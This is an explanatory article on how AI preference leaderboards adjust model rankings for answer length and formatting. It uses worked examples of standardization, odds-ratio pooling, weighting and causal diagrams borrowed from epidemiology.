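# Adjusting AI preference evaluations for length and formatting with methods from epidemiology

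## How models are ranked by preference, and why style is a problem

Preference evaluation compares large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by collecting judgments about which of two answers is better. It suits requests that have no answer key, such as a letter of complaint or advice about a difficult colleague. The person or program judging the answers can be influenced by how they look. Longer answers, and answers with more headings, lists and bold type, tend to win. Several organisations that publish rankings therefore adjust them for length and formatting, using statistical methods like those epidemiologists use to compare groups of people who differ in age or illness. For example, a town of pensioners has a higher death rate than a student town even if its air is cleaner, so a fair comparison of the two has to adjust for age. Whether the length of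 an answer is comparable to the age of a town's population is a harder question, and it is central to the subject.

### Comparisons and voters

Preference rankings are built from pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees one prompt and two answers and decides which answer is better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairs because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading rubric, but anyone can pick the better of two answers. Their website was the first large arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, reads the two answers side by side, and votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who cannot choose may continue the conversation before voting. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to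 Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast after seeing the names does not count. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

Other arenas set up the comparison differently. On Compar:IA, which the French government runs, users can pick the two models themselves, and such pairs produced 19% of the decisive votes analysed in *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). The data company Scale AI inserts comparisons into ordinary chats, so a user talking to one model occasionally sees its next answer beside a rival model's (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

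The voter can also be an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better, usually on a fixed set of prompts. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents such judges as a scalable substitute for human preferences, which would be expensive to collect. Its example is MT-Bench, a series of open-ended questions that test conversation over several turns. Fixed prompts allow every model to be compared on the same questions, but Chiang and colleagues point out that a fixed test can leak into the training data of new models, after which a good result means little. An arena gets new questions every day but has no control over who asks them.

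### From votes to scores

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred to its opponent's. Its weakness is that it depends on which opponents the model faces. Chiang and colleagues deliberately ran more comparisons between models of similar strength, where the result was most uncertain. A model that mostly faces its equals wins about half the time, however good it is.

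The Bradley-Terry model deals with unequal opposition. It is a logistic model that gives each AI model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference in strengths. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a paper by Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and its later formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If β stands for strength, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

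Suppose model A has strength 0.8 and model B has strength 0.3. The difference is 0.5, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 1 / 1.607 ≈ 0.62, so A should win about 62 of every 100 votes between them. Equal strengths give 50. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction, so only the differences between strengths are meaningful, and each publisher can choose its own zero point.

Most arenas rescale strengths to resemble chess ratings. Zilinskas and colleagues set the average at 1,000 and multiply strengths by about 174, so a model 400 points ahead of another has 10-to-1 odds of beating it. The earlier gap of 0.5 becomes 87 points, and a gap of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes.

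A computer estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one column for each AI model, which holds +1 when that model's answer was on the left, −1 when it was on the right and 0 when the model wasn't in the comparison. Arena style control adds more columns to this regression, such as the difference in length between the two answers.

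When the schedule of comparisons is balanced, the Bradley-Terry model may rank systems no differently from their average win rates. The two methods produced exactly the same order in *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for building data dashboards in which an LLM judge compares eight systems on 120 fixed tasks. The Bradley-Terry model also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as Fang and colleagues note, and it misjudges contests between closely related models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. The effect also varied with how similar the two models' wording and formatting were, so presentation matters to how well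 a single unadjusted score predicts votes.

### Style and substance

A style feature is a measurable property of an answer's presentation, such as its length or its number of headers, lists or bold phrases. Substance is what the answer says, including its correctness, relevance and completeness. Adjustments target style partly because software can count style features in a fraction of a second, while judging substance requires a reader who knows the subject.

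The raw association between length and votes can be large. In Scale AI's arena, an answer 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, with ties making up part of the remainder. The longer answers may also have contained more worth reading, so neither figure shows that voters like length for its own sake.

The effect of length is easier to see with LLM judges, because researchers can give them deliberately altered answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on two kinds of pair. In the first, the longer answer had added filler, and the judges disagreed about which answer was better. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the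 shorter answer at −0.12. In the second, the shorter answer was missing some of its original content, and all five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A token count alone would not distinguish the filler in the first kind of pair from the additional content in the second.

It is unsettled how strongly judges favour longer answers in general. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which GPT-4, acting as judge, tended to prefer the longer of two answers of comparable quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no such tendency among 21 judges on MT-Bench, with no score above 0.011, but warns against applying the result to other tasks or grading instructions. The two 2026 tests of judges used different material, so their numbers do not contradict each other, but they make it unwise to assume that all judges share one fixed "length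 bias".

Formatting raises the same difficulty. A numbered list makes a recipe better by helping the cook find the next step, but it only decorates a two-sentence reply to a yes-or-no question. In the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that having more code blocks (boxes that set program code apart from the text) went with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests, for each standard deviation of difference between the answers. They call this breakdown exploratory because simple keyword rules sorted the requests and nobody had validated the sorting. Still, it is what one would expect if voters respond partly to whether the formatting is useful.

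Researchers also disagree about which features to count as style. In the Arena team's first adjusted ranking, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang counted tokens, headers, bold phrases and lists (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone, with tone graded in five steps from very negative to very positive. Scale AI includes the time an answer takes to load, which is not a property of the text. Zilinskas and colleagues add readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They avoid calling varied vocabulary "richness" because an answer full of the right technical terms would also score high. This supposed style feature may therefore reflect knowledge of the subject.

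### Two invented models

Suppose a model called Terse gives short, plain answers and rarely gets a fact wrong. Another, called Florid, writes three times as much, with headings and bold type, and makes more mistakes. Florid wins 550 of 1,000 battles between them, which is a win rate of 55%, or a lead of about 35 points on the arena scale.

Florid could have got this result by winning 400 of 500 battles on how-to prompts, where its extra steps helped people, and only 150 of 500 on factual prompts, where voters noticed the errors.

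In another scenario, the result depends on the voters and not on the prompts. Half of the voters skimmed and chose the answer that looked more thorough, which gave Florid 400 wins out of 500. The other half read closely and chose Florid 150 times out of 500, so its total is again 550.

The score is 55% in both histories, and more votes of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. But Florid's length helped the people who asked in the first history, while in the second it mostly impressed people who had not read the answers. A win for Terse would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from accuracy or from voters who penalize long answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it judged padded ones. Li and colleagues introduce their own adjustment with a similar pair of models and say that the question of which is better is "not one dimensional". Chiang and colleagues found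 that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is somewhat reassuring. But the votes that disagree could still be systematically biased, and experts may also like well-laid-out answers.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Scale AI describes length and formatting as confounding variables. So do Li and colleagues, who add that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Epidemiologists define the term more strictly, by a variable's position in a diagram where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. That position determines whether adjusting for the variable will help or do harm.

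A confounder affects both the thing being compared and the outcome, so ignoring it distorts the comparison. Suppose ambulances take the most severely ill patients to a university hospital and the rest to a district hospital. Severity affects both where patients go and whether they die, so a causal diagram would have an arrow from severity to hospital and another from severity to death. The university hospital can have a higher death rate even if its doctors are better. Comparing patients of equal severity removes this distortion.

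A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, for example, blood pressure is a mediator. An analyst who compared only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment would miss this benefit and might wrongly conclude that the drug doesn't work.

A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Conditioning on it, for example by studying only cases that share one value of it, can make those causes appear related when they are not. Hospital admission is a collider because broken hips and pneumonia can both cause it. If the two conditions are unrelated in the town as a whole, a researcher who studies only inpatients will still find that pneumonia is more common among those without a broken hip. Those patients must have been admitted for some other reason, which is quite often pneumonia.

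In a spreadsheet, all three cases can appear as an extra column correlated with both the treatment and the outcome. Calculations on the columns alone generally can't show which way the causal arrows run, so determining that requires knowing how the data arose. For example, an answer's length is correlated with both the model that wrote it and the vote it received, and more than one causal diagram fits those correlations.

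### What an adjusted ranking is for

Before choosing a method, an analyst has to define the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. In medicine, for example, the effect of prescribing a drug differs from the effect of taking it, because some patients never take what they are prescribed. A trial can measure one of these effects well but provide little information about the other.

Rankings involve such choices even before style is considered. Because their site showed some pairs of models more often than others, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that its pair would appear. They prefer scores that describe how models would compare if all pairs appeared equally often, rather than as often as the site actually showed them. Style adds another choice. An analyst might want to know how often people would prefer model A to model B when each writes as it usually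 does, or how often they would prefer A if the two answers matched in length and formatting. *RSI Arena* (2026) rates models with a style-controlled Bradley-Terry model and states that a 100-point gap means winning 64% of votes when the two answers do not differ in style. In an unadjusted ranking, the same gap would describe answers as the models actually write them.

Many prominent rankings now make some adjustment for style. According to *RSI Arena*, style control has been the default view of Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's released leaderboard history has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks, but only a single version for web development, images and video. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025, because style had different effects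 there than in ordinary chat. Compar:IA turns style control on by default, and Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. AlpacaEval, which relies on LLM judges, has a length-controlled version.

Companies have reason to care which version of a leaderboard people read. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Developers also build models with these votes in mind. In April 2025, LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Whether style control is on by default can affect rankings more than a new model release. Zilinskas and colleagues found that switching it on in the live Compar:IA leaderboard on 27 July 2026 moved GPT-5.3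 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

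## Stratification, standardization and weighting, worked on a win rate

A model's win rate depends partly on which comparisons it took part in. Epidemiologists have had the same problem with death rates since at least the 1840s, and several of their remedies need only a table of counts. Prompt difficulty is a good variable for learning these methods because a prompt exists before any model answers it. Adjusting for length uses the same arithmetic, but the result is harder to interpret because the model itself determines the length.

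### Age-adjusted death rates

The US crude death rate (deaths divided by population) rose from 852 to 880 per 100,000 between 1979 and 1995. In *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, the official account of the US method, Anderson and Rosenberg (1998) attribute the rise to the growing share of old people. The age-adjusted rate fell from 577 to 504 over the same years.

Anderson and Rosenberg illustrate the adjustment with two invented groups of 10,000 people. People aged 65 or over make up 60% of one group and 10% of the other. The older group has 20, 40 and 60 deaths per 1,000 among its young, middle-aged and old members, which is lower at every age than the younger group's 30, 50 and 70. Its crude rate is still higher, at 50 per 1,000 compared with 40, because so many of its members are old. Anderson and Rosenberg then apply both sets of rates to a standard population that is 30% young,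 30% middle-aged and 40% old. The older group's adjusted rate is 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 42, and the younger group's is 52. Neither adjusted rate is the death rate of a real population, so the two are useful only for comparison with each other.

Each age group is a stratum, and averaging over strata with one common set of weights is called direct standardization. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) begins the method's history with the actuary F. G. P. Neison, who apparently worked it out over Christmas 1843. Edwin Chadwick had just proposed comparing districts by average age at death, and Neison objected that no two districts have the same mix of ages.

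### Two models with different prompts

Suppose models A and B are never compared directly, but each is compared with the same baseline model 1,000 times. Some prompts are easy, meaning both models usually beat the baseline on them, and the rest are hard.

| | Easy prompts won | Hard prompts won | All prompts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 140 of 200 (70%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |
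| Model B | 520 of 800 (65%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

A has a higher win rate than B on both easy and hard prompts, but its overall win rate is 13 points lower. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, or the Yule–Simpson paradox. It happens here because 80% of A's prompts were hard and 80% of B's were easy. Difficulty is a confounder because it affected both which model got a prompt and how likely that model was to win.

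A site that always assigned models at random would almost never produce such a large imbalance. But some sites, such as Compar:IA, let users choose, and a user with a hard question may well choose the model with the better reputation. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with routers, which are programs that send each request to one of several models. If a router sends harder requests to a larger model, an unadjusted comparison of the logs can make the larger model look worse.

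Direct standardization replaces each model's own mix of prompts with a common one:

$$\text{standardized win rate of model } m = \sum_s w_s \, p_{m,s}$$

Here $p_{m,s}$ is model m's win rate in stratum s. The weights $w_s$ add up to one and are the same for every model. With half the weight on each kind of prompt, A scores 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, and B scores 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 35% = 50%.

The 2,000 prompts together also happen to be half easy and half hard, so the 55% estimates the share of them that A would have won if it had answered them all. This interpretation requires A's hard prompts to resemble B's hard prompts, and A's easy prompts to resemble B's easy ones. If A's hard prompts were research mathematics and B's were crossword clues, they would not be comparable even though both are labeled "hard", and the five-point lead could be badly wrong.

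### Observed and expected wins

Indirect standardization keeps each model's own prompts but replaces its win rates with pooled ones. Together the two models won 660 of 1,000 easy comparisons (66%) and 390 of 1,000 hard ones (39%). At those rates, A would have won 200 × 0.66 + 800 × 0.39 = 444 comparisons. It won 460, so its ratio of actual to expected wins is 460/444 ≈ 1.04. B would have won 606 and won 590, so its ratio is 590/606 ≈ 0.97. The same ratio calculated for deaths instead of wins is called the standardized mortality ratio.

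Researchers who compare hospitals use both direct and indirect standardization. *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation* (Susmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines each by a hypothetical experiment. Direct standardization estimates what would happen if one hospital treated every patient in the region. Indirect standardization estimates how a hospital's actual patients would have fared if they had been randomly assigned to hospitals that treat similar people. The paper applies both methods to dialysis centres in New York State, measuring how often patients had an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days.

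Unlike the direct method, the indirect method doesn't need a hospital's own results for each group of patients, so it can be used for a heart hospital that never sees children. For a language model, the analyst needs only the model's total wins, its mix of prompts, and the pool's win rate on each type of prompt.

Its disadvantage is that each ratio describes a different population. Suppose models C and D both win 70% of easy comparisons and 35% of hard ones. C gets A's mix of prompts and wins 420 times, against 444 expected at the pooled rates above, for a ratio of 0.95. D gets B's mix and wins 630 times, against 606 expected, for a ratio of 1.04. Because both models beat the pooled rate on easy prompts and fall short of it on hard ones, D appears better just for having more easy prompts. Direct standardization to an equal mix gives both models 52.5%.

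Keiding and Clayton report that, for this reason, the statistician Udny Yule considered indirect standardization "hardly a method of standardisation at all". That seems too harsh if the aim is to judge one hospital or one model against an average, but it's fair for a league table. The ratios 1.04 and 0.97 put A and B in the right order, but their sizes aren't strictly comparable.

Expected counts also depend on how finely the analyst divides the data. Keiding and Clayton reproduce a calculation by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who studied the 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. National death rates for men of the same ages predicted 301 deaths, so the doctors' death rate seemed to be 13% above normal. But death rates were higher in towns, where most doctors lived. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside raised the expected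 number to 392, which put the doctors 13% below normal. Westergaard advised dividing the data further until the answer stopped changing. This is sensible, but it only works for recorded variables, and arenas don't record how carefully voters read the answers.

### Pooling odds ratios

*Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease* (Mantel and Haenszel, 1959) covers studies that start with sick and healthy people and look back at their habits. Such studies don't yield disease rates, which direct standardization needs, but they do yield odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens for each time it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

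On easy prompts A's odds of winning are 140/60 ≈ 2.33 and B's are 520/280 ≈ 1.86, a ratio of 1.26. On hard prompts the ratio is 1.24. The Mantel-Haenszel estimator combines the strata by adding up cross-products, each divided by the number of comparisons in its stratum:

$$\frac{(140 \times 280)/1000 + (320 \times 130)/1000}{(60 \times 520)/1000 + (480 \times 70)/1000} = \frac{80.8}{64.8} \approx 1.25$$

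The numerator multiplies A's wins by B's losses, and the denominator multiplies A's losses by B's wins. The same calculation on the totals, ignoring difficulty, gives 0.59.

These figures can be converted to Bradley-Terry scores, because the difference between two strengths is the logarithm of an odds ratio. An unadjusted fit would put A about 91 points behind B on the arena scale. A fit with an extra column for difficulty, like the columns that style control adds, would put A about 38 points ahead, which agrees with Mantel and Haenszel's method.

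A pooled odds ratio is informative only when the odds ratios are similar across strata. Mantel and Haenszel insisted that they were not assuming equal ratios, but Keiding and Clayton argue that the estimator's usefulness still depends on the ratios being equal. In the earlier example of two models, Florid's odds of beating Terse were 4 on how-to prompts and 0.43 on factual ones, so a pooled value between them would not describe either type of prompt.

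The standardized win rates of 55% and 50% correspond to an odds ratio of (55/45)/(50/50) ≈ 1.22, or 35 points instead of 38. Both calculations are correct, but averaging percentages produces a different quantity from averaging odds, even in a perfectly randomized experiment. A Bradley-Terry gap "at equal difficulty" and a gap in standardized win rates are therefore different estimands. They are close here, but a publisher should say which one it reports.

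### Weighting the votes

Weighting the votes also gives A's 55%. A had 200 easy prompts and 800 hard ones. An equal mix of 1,000 would have 500 of each, so each easy vote counts 500/200 = 2.5 times and each hard vote counts 500/800 = 0.625 times. A's weighted wins are 140 × 2.5 + 320 × 0.625 = 550 out of 1,000. For B, each easy vote counts 0.625 times and each hard vote 2.5 times, so its weighted wins are 520 × 0.625 + 70 × 2.5 = 500 out of 1,000.

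These are inverse probability weights. Of the 1,000 easy prompts in the pool, 200 went to A, so an easy prompt had a 0.2 probability of reaching A and gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Each easy prompt that A answered represents itself and four that went to B. A hard prompt had a 0.8 probability of reaching A, which gives a weight of 1.25. Halving both weights to keep the total at 1,000 gives 2.5 and 0.625. Keiding and Clayton show that standardizing to the total population is always equivalent to this weighting.

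Weighting reduces precision because a few votes make up much of the weighted total. A's 1,000 weighted votes contain about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. The raw gap of 13 points in B's favour has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 17 points, while the standardized gap of 5 points in A's favour has one from just below zero to about 10. A reader who looked only at the error bars would trust the raw comparison more, even though it ranks the models in the wrong order.

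Arenas need weights for pairs of models as well as for prompts. Chiang and colleagues apply such weights, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains what can go wrong without them. When votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the pairs that a site shows most often have the most influence on the scores. Two sites with the same voters can then publish different rankings, however many votes they collect.

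Suppose, for example, that preferences form a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each with 70% of the votes. A site that mostly shows P against Q and Q against R will rank P first and R last, while one that mostly shows Q against R and R against P will rank Q first and P last.

### Predicting votes that nobody cast

Two strata are easy to tabulate, but real prompts differ in topic, language, length and much else. A table with a cell for every combination would be mostly empty. The usual solution is an outcome model, a regression or machine-learning model that predicts the vote from the prompt and from which AI model answered it. The analyst then averages its predictions over one common set of prompts. The general statement of this is the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986:

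$$E[Y^{A}] = \sum_x P(Y = 1 \mid \text{model} = A,\; X = x)\; P(X = x)$$

The left side is the average result we would see if A answered every prompt. The right side contains A's chance of winning on prompts of type x and the share of such prompts in the pool. With two types of prompt, this is direct standardization. With thousands of types, the analyst fits the outcome model to the recorded votes, uses it to predict A's result on every prompt in the pool, including those that went to B, and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same for B. On the example data, a logistic regression with one term for the AI model and one for difficulty gives 55% for A and 50% for B, after rounding.

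The weakness of the g-formula is that a wrong outcome model produces a wrong answer. Inverse probability weighting avoids the outcome model, but it needs the right probability that each prompt reached each AI model. A doubly robust estimator uses both and is right if either one is right. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives it in this form, for n prompts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \hat\mu_A(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\, \text{A answered}} \frac{y_i - \hat\mu_A(x_i)}{\hat\pi_A(x_i)}$$

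Here $\hat\mu_A$ is the predicted chance that A wins, $y_i$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $\hat\pi_A$ is the estimated probability that the prompt went to A. The first sum is the g-formula. The second weights the outcome model's errors on the observed votes to represent the whole pool.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 46% for A on every prompt, which is 24 points too low on easy prompts and 6 points too high on hard ones. The right weights make easy and hard prompts count equally, so the average correction is 0.5 × 24 − 0.5 × 6 = 9 points, and the estimate is 46% + 9 points = 55%. Now suppose the outcome model correctly predicts 70% and 40%, but the analyst gives every vote the same weight. The errors average to zero within each stratum, so the correction is zero even with the wrong weights, and the estimate stays at 55%. If both the predictions and the weights are wrong,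 the errors of +24 points on 200 votes and −6 points on 800 cancel, and the estimate is 46%, the same as the raw win rate.

If both models are wrong, a doubly robust estimate may have more bias than ordinary regression or weighting alone, according to *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates*. In *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) stress that the analyst must have measured all the relevant variables. If nobody had recorded which prompts were hard, neither model could have corrected for difficulty.

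### The choice of reference mix

A leads B by five points in both strata, so it will lead by five points under any mix of easy and hard prompts. The ranking of Terse and Florid, however, depends on the mix. Florid won 80% of how-to battles and 30% of factual ones, so it wins overall when how-to prompts make up more than 40% of the mix. If a quarter of the prompts are how-to questions, Florid's win rate is 42.5% and Terse ranks higher.

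The choice of standard population can greatly change age-adjusted death rates. When the US government replaced its 1940 standard population with one for the year 2000, it gave older people more weight. Anderson and Rosenberg calculate that this raised the age-adjusted death rate for 1995 from 504 to 919 per 100,000. The ratio of the Black death rate to the white death rate fell from 1.6 to 1.4, because the gap between the two groups is smaller in old age. The trend in cancer mortality between 1979 and 1995 even reversed, from a 0.7% fall under the old standard to a 3.8% rise under the new one. Cancer deaths had become rarer among the young and more common among the old, and the new standard gave the old more weight.

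Anderson and Rosenberg say that no correct standard exists. They advise picking one that isn't abnormal for the populations in question and publishing the age-specific rates next to the adjusted one. The same advice works for model rankings. A site could standardize to its own recent traffic, to an equal mix of categories, or to the requests a particular company expects. All three are defensible, and readers need the win rates by category to see whether the choice matters.

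Another option is to let the reader choose the prompts. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry strength for every AI model on that prompt. This produces a leaderboard for any single prompt or any set of prompts a user supplies.

### Preference rankings that adjust for the prompt

Bringing prompts into a Bradley-Terry model takes some care, because both answers respond to the same prompt. A feature that added the same amount to both strengths would cancel out of the difference between them. So each AI model needs its own coefficient for each feature. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), which compares recommendation algorithms across datasets, a competitor's strength is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features:

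$$\text{strength of } i = \beta_{i0} + \beta_{i1}x_1 + \dots + \beta_{id}x_d$$

This takes n(d + 1) parameters for n competitors and d features, or 220 for 20 competitors and 10 features. The paper reports that the simple version tends to reproduce the global ranking, with the features having little or no effect. Style differences avoid this problem because the two answers usually differ in length, and a single length coefficient can work for every model.

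When a model's strength varies with the prompt, an overall ranking has to average over some mix of prompts. Li and Li (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Covariate-adjusted Bradley-Terry Model with Covariate Shift*, let the analyst choose that mix, which can differ from the one in the data. They define a model's overall strength by the covariate-adjusted Bradley-Terry model that comes closest to the true preferences under the chosen mix, so the estimand still has a definite meaning when real votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They tested their estimators in simulations and applied them to human preferences between language models.

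Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, do without the Bradley-Terry assumption. They start from the probability of each verdict, for every pair of models on every prompt, and define a score as some function of those probabilities averaged over prompts:

$$\theta = E[F(\mu(X))]$$

X is the prompt, μ(X) is the set of verdict probabilities, and the analyst chooses F. One choice is the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating each of the others, which is close to a standardized win rate. A second is the set of Bradley-Terry strengths that best fits each prompt. A third is rank centrality, which scores each model by the share of time a person would spend with it if they kept switching between models according to the verdict probabilities.

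They compared two ways of estimating the scores. The plug-in method, which is the g-formula, trains a classifier to predict votes and averages its predictions. The debiased method adds a weighted correction from the recorded votes, as a doubly robust estimator does. In simulations with known true scores, the correction cut the error by about half or more, and it improved the confidence intervals much more. A 95% interval should contain the true score in about 95 of 100 runs. For Borda scores with 1,000 prompts, the plug-in intervals contained it 17% of the time and the debiased ones 94%. Tripling the data didn't help the plug-in intervals, which then contained it 15% of the time. The debiased intervals for Bradley-Terry scores were also somewhat too narrow, containing the true score between 85% and 90% of the time.

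Frauen and colleagues then analysed real Chatbot Arena data with 32,980 prompts and 20 models, describing each prompt by its vocabulary and a toxicity score. The rankings were close to the published ranking for that dataset. The plug-in scores were similar to the debiased ones, but their intervals were extremely narrow, and the simulations suggest that they were too narrow. Some models also changed rank when the score was defined differently, and Bradley-Terry scores gave the order furthest from the published one. On this dataset, adjusting for prompts affected the order of the models less than it affected how confident we should be in that order.

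That uncertainty can be large. Sargent and colleagues found that the top model's possible ranks on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 ran from 1 to 29. To narrow such ranges, they add an LLM judge's predicted votes on many extra prompts and use the human votes to correct the judge's errors. This method resembles the doubly robust estimator above, with the judge as the outcome model. It reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% in their synthetic experiments.

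### Overlap

All these calculations need data in every stratum that gets nonzero weight. If A had received no easy prompts, its easy win rate would be unknown and its weight for easy prompts would be 500 divided by zero. A's win rate is 40% on hard prompts and could be anything from 0% to 100% on easy ones, so its standardized win rate could lie anywhere between 20% and 70%.

Having very few votes in a stratum is nearly as bad. If only 10 of A's 1,000 prompts had been easy, each of those votes would count 50 times. Changing one of them would move A's score by five points, its whole lead over B.

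Comparisons of hospitals have the same problem, which Susmann and colleagues describe as a violation of positivity (another name for overlap). An outcome model will still produce a figure for patients that a hospital never treats, but that figure is an extrapolation and may be far off. Indirect standardization avoids this by considering only the patients each hospital did treat, but its results are then not comparable between hospitals.

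An analyst without overlap can drop the empty stratum and compare A with B on hard prompts only, which answers a narrower question. Frauen and colleagues mention capping extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but pulls the score back towards the model's own mix of prompts, so some of the original bias returns. They also suggest that future work report ranges, like the 20% to 70% above, where assumptions about the missing votes are weak.

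Pairs of models can lack overlap too. A and B never met, so predicting a match between them from their results against the baseline depends entirely on the Bradley-Terry formula. Li and Li offer estimators that work when some pairs have no votes, if the formula holds for prompts of each type. A site can also prevent the problem through its choice of which pairs to show. Sargent and colleagues prove that, unless the LLM judge is perfect, a site must keep showing some pairs at random to get reliable confidence intervals for its ranking.

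Frauen and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt, the votes people cast are representative of the ones they didn't, and none of these methods corrects the result if that assumption is wrong. If visitors often leave without voting when an answer is too long to read, the remaining votes will come from people with more patience for long answers.

### The same arithmetic with strata of length

The columns of the table could also be long and short answers. Suppose both models received the same 1,000 prompts. A wrote 200 long answers, winning 70% of those comparisons, and 800 short ones, winning 40%. B wrote 800 long answers, winning 65%, and 200 short ones, winning 35%. Equal weights again give A 55% and B 50%. Indirect standardization, Mantel-Haenszel pooling and the weights of 2.5 and 0.625 carry over unchanged. The length-balanced win rate, a correction for LLM judges, also averages over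 strata of length.

The two cases differ in how a comparison gets into its column. A site's operator could send A more easy prompts without changing A. To get more long answers from A, somebody would have to change A or its instructions, and nobody would have voted on the new answers. The 55% now describes a hypothetical version of A that writes long answers half the time and, when it does, wins as often as the real A did on the 200 prompts where it wrote at length. It is no longer a forecast of A's score on a different set of prompts.

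Those 200 prompts may be unusual. Perhaps A wrote at length only when the question required it, while B did so almost every time. A's long answers would then mostly be replies to complicated questions, while B's would include replies to simple ones. Although both models received the same prompts, comparing their long answers would compare performance on different prompts. The adjustment would create the kind of imbalance that standardization is supposed to remove.

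Edward Simpson showed in 1951 that one cannot settle such cases from the numbers alone, in an example that Keiding and Clayton recount. He labelled the same table of counts in two ways. In the medical version, a treatment seems useless across all patients but helps both men and women, with an odds ratio of 1.2 in each group, and the right conclusion is that it helps. In the other version, a baby has played with a pack of cards and dirtied the red cards and the court cards most. Colour is associated with being a court card among both the clean and the dirty cards, again with an odds ratio of 1.2, but there is no association in the full pack, and the right conclusion is that there is none. The versions differ because a patient's sex comes before the treatment, whereas the dirt comes after the card's colour. A prompt's difficulty is like the patient's sex because it comes before the model's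 answer, and the answer's length is like the dirt because it comes after.

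## Whether style is a confounder, a mediator or part of the answer

A battle between two AI models starts with a prompt. The site then chooses two models, each model writes an answer with some substance and some style, and a voter picks one of the answers. Drawing these events as a causal graph makes it clearer what an adjustment for style removes.

### The causal graph of one comparison

The graph has five variables: prompt, model, substance, style and vote. The prompt has arrows to substance and style, because requests for a proof and a haiku lead to different content and lengths. It also has an arrow to the vote, because voters look for different things in each. The model has arrows to substance and style, which both have arrows to the vote. Substance also has an arrow to style, because giving another reason takes more words and often another bullet point.

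Voters don't know the models' names until after they vote, so a model can affect the result only through what it writes. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow directly from the model to the vote. A model's "direct effect", the part that doesn't run through measured style, is the effect of its substance and of any unmeasured presentation.

An answer's style can't affect which model is chosen, because the site chooses the models before either answer exists. Style is therefore usually a mediator of the model's effect on the user's preference. The length a user requests can be a confounder, however, even though the actual length is not. Where users can choose the model, someone who wants a one-line reply may ask for it in the prompt and also pick a fast model.

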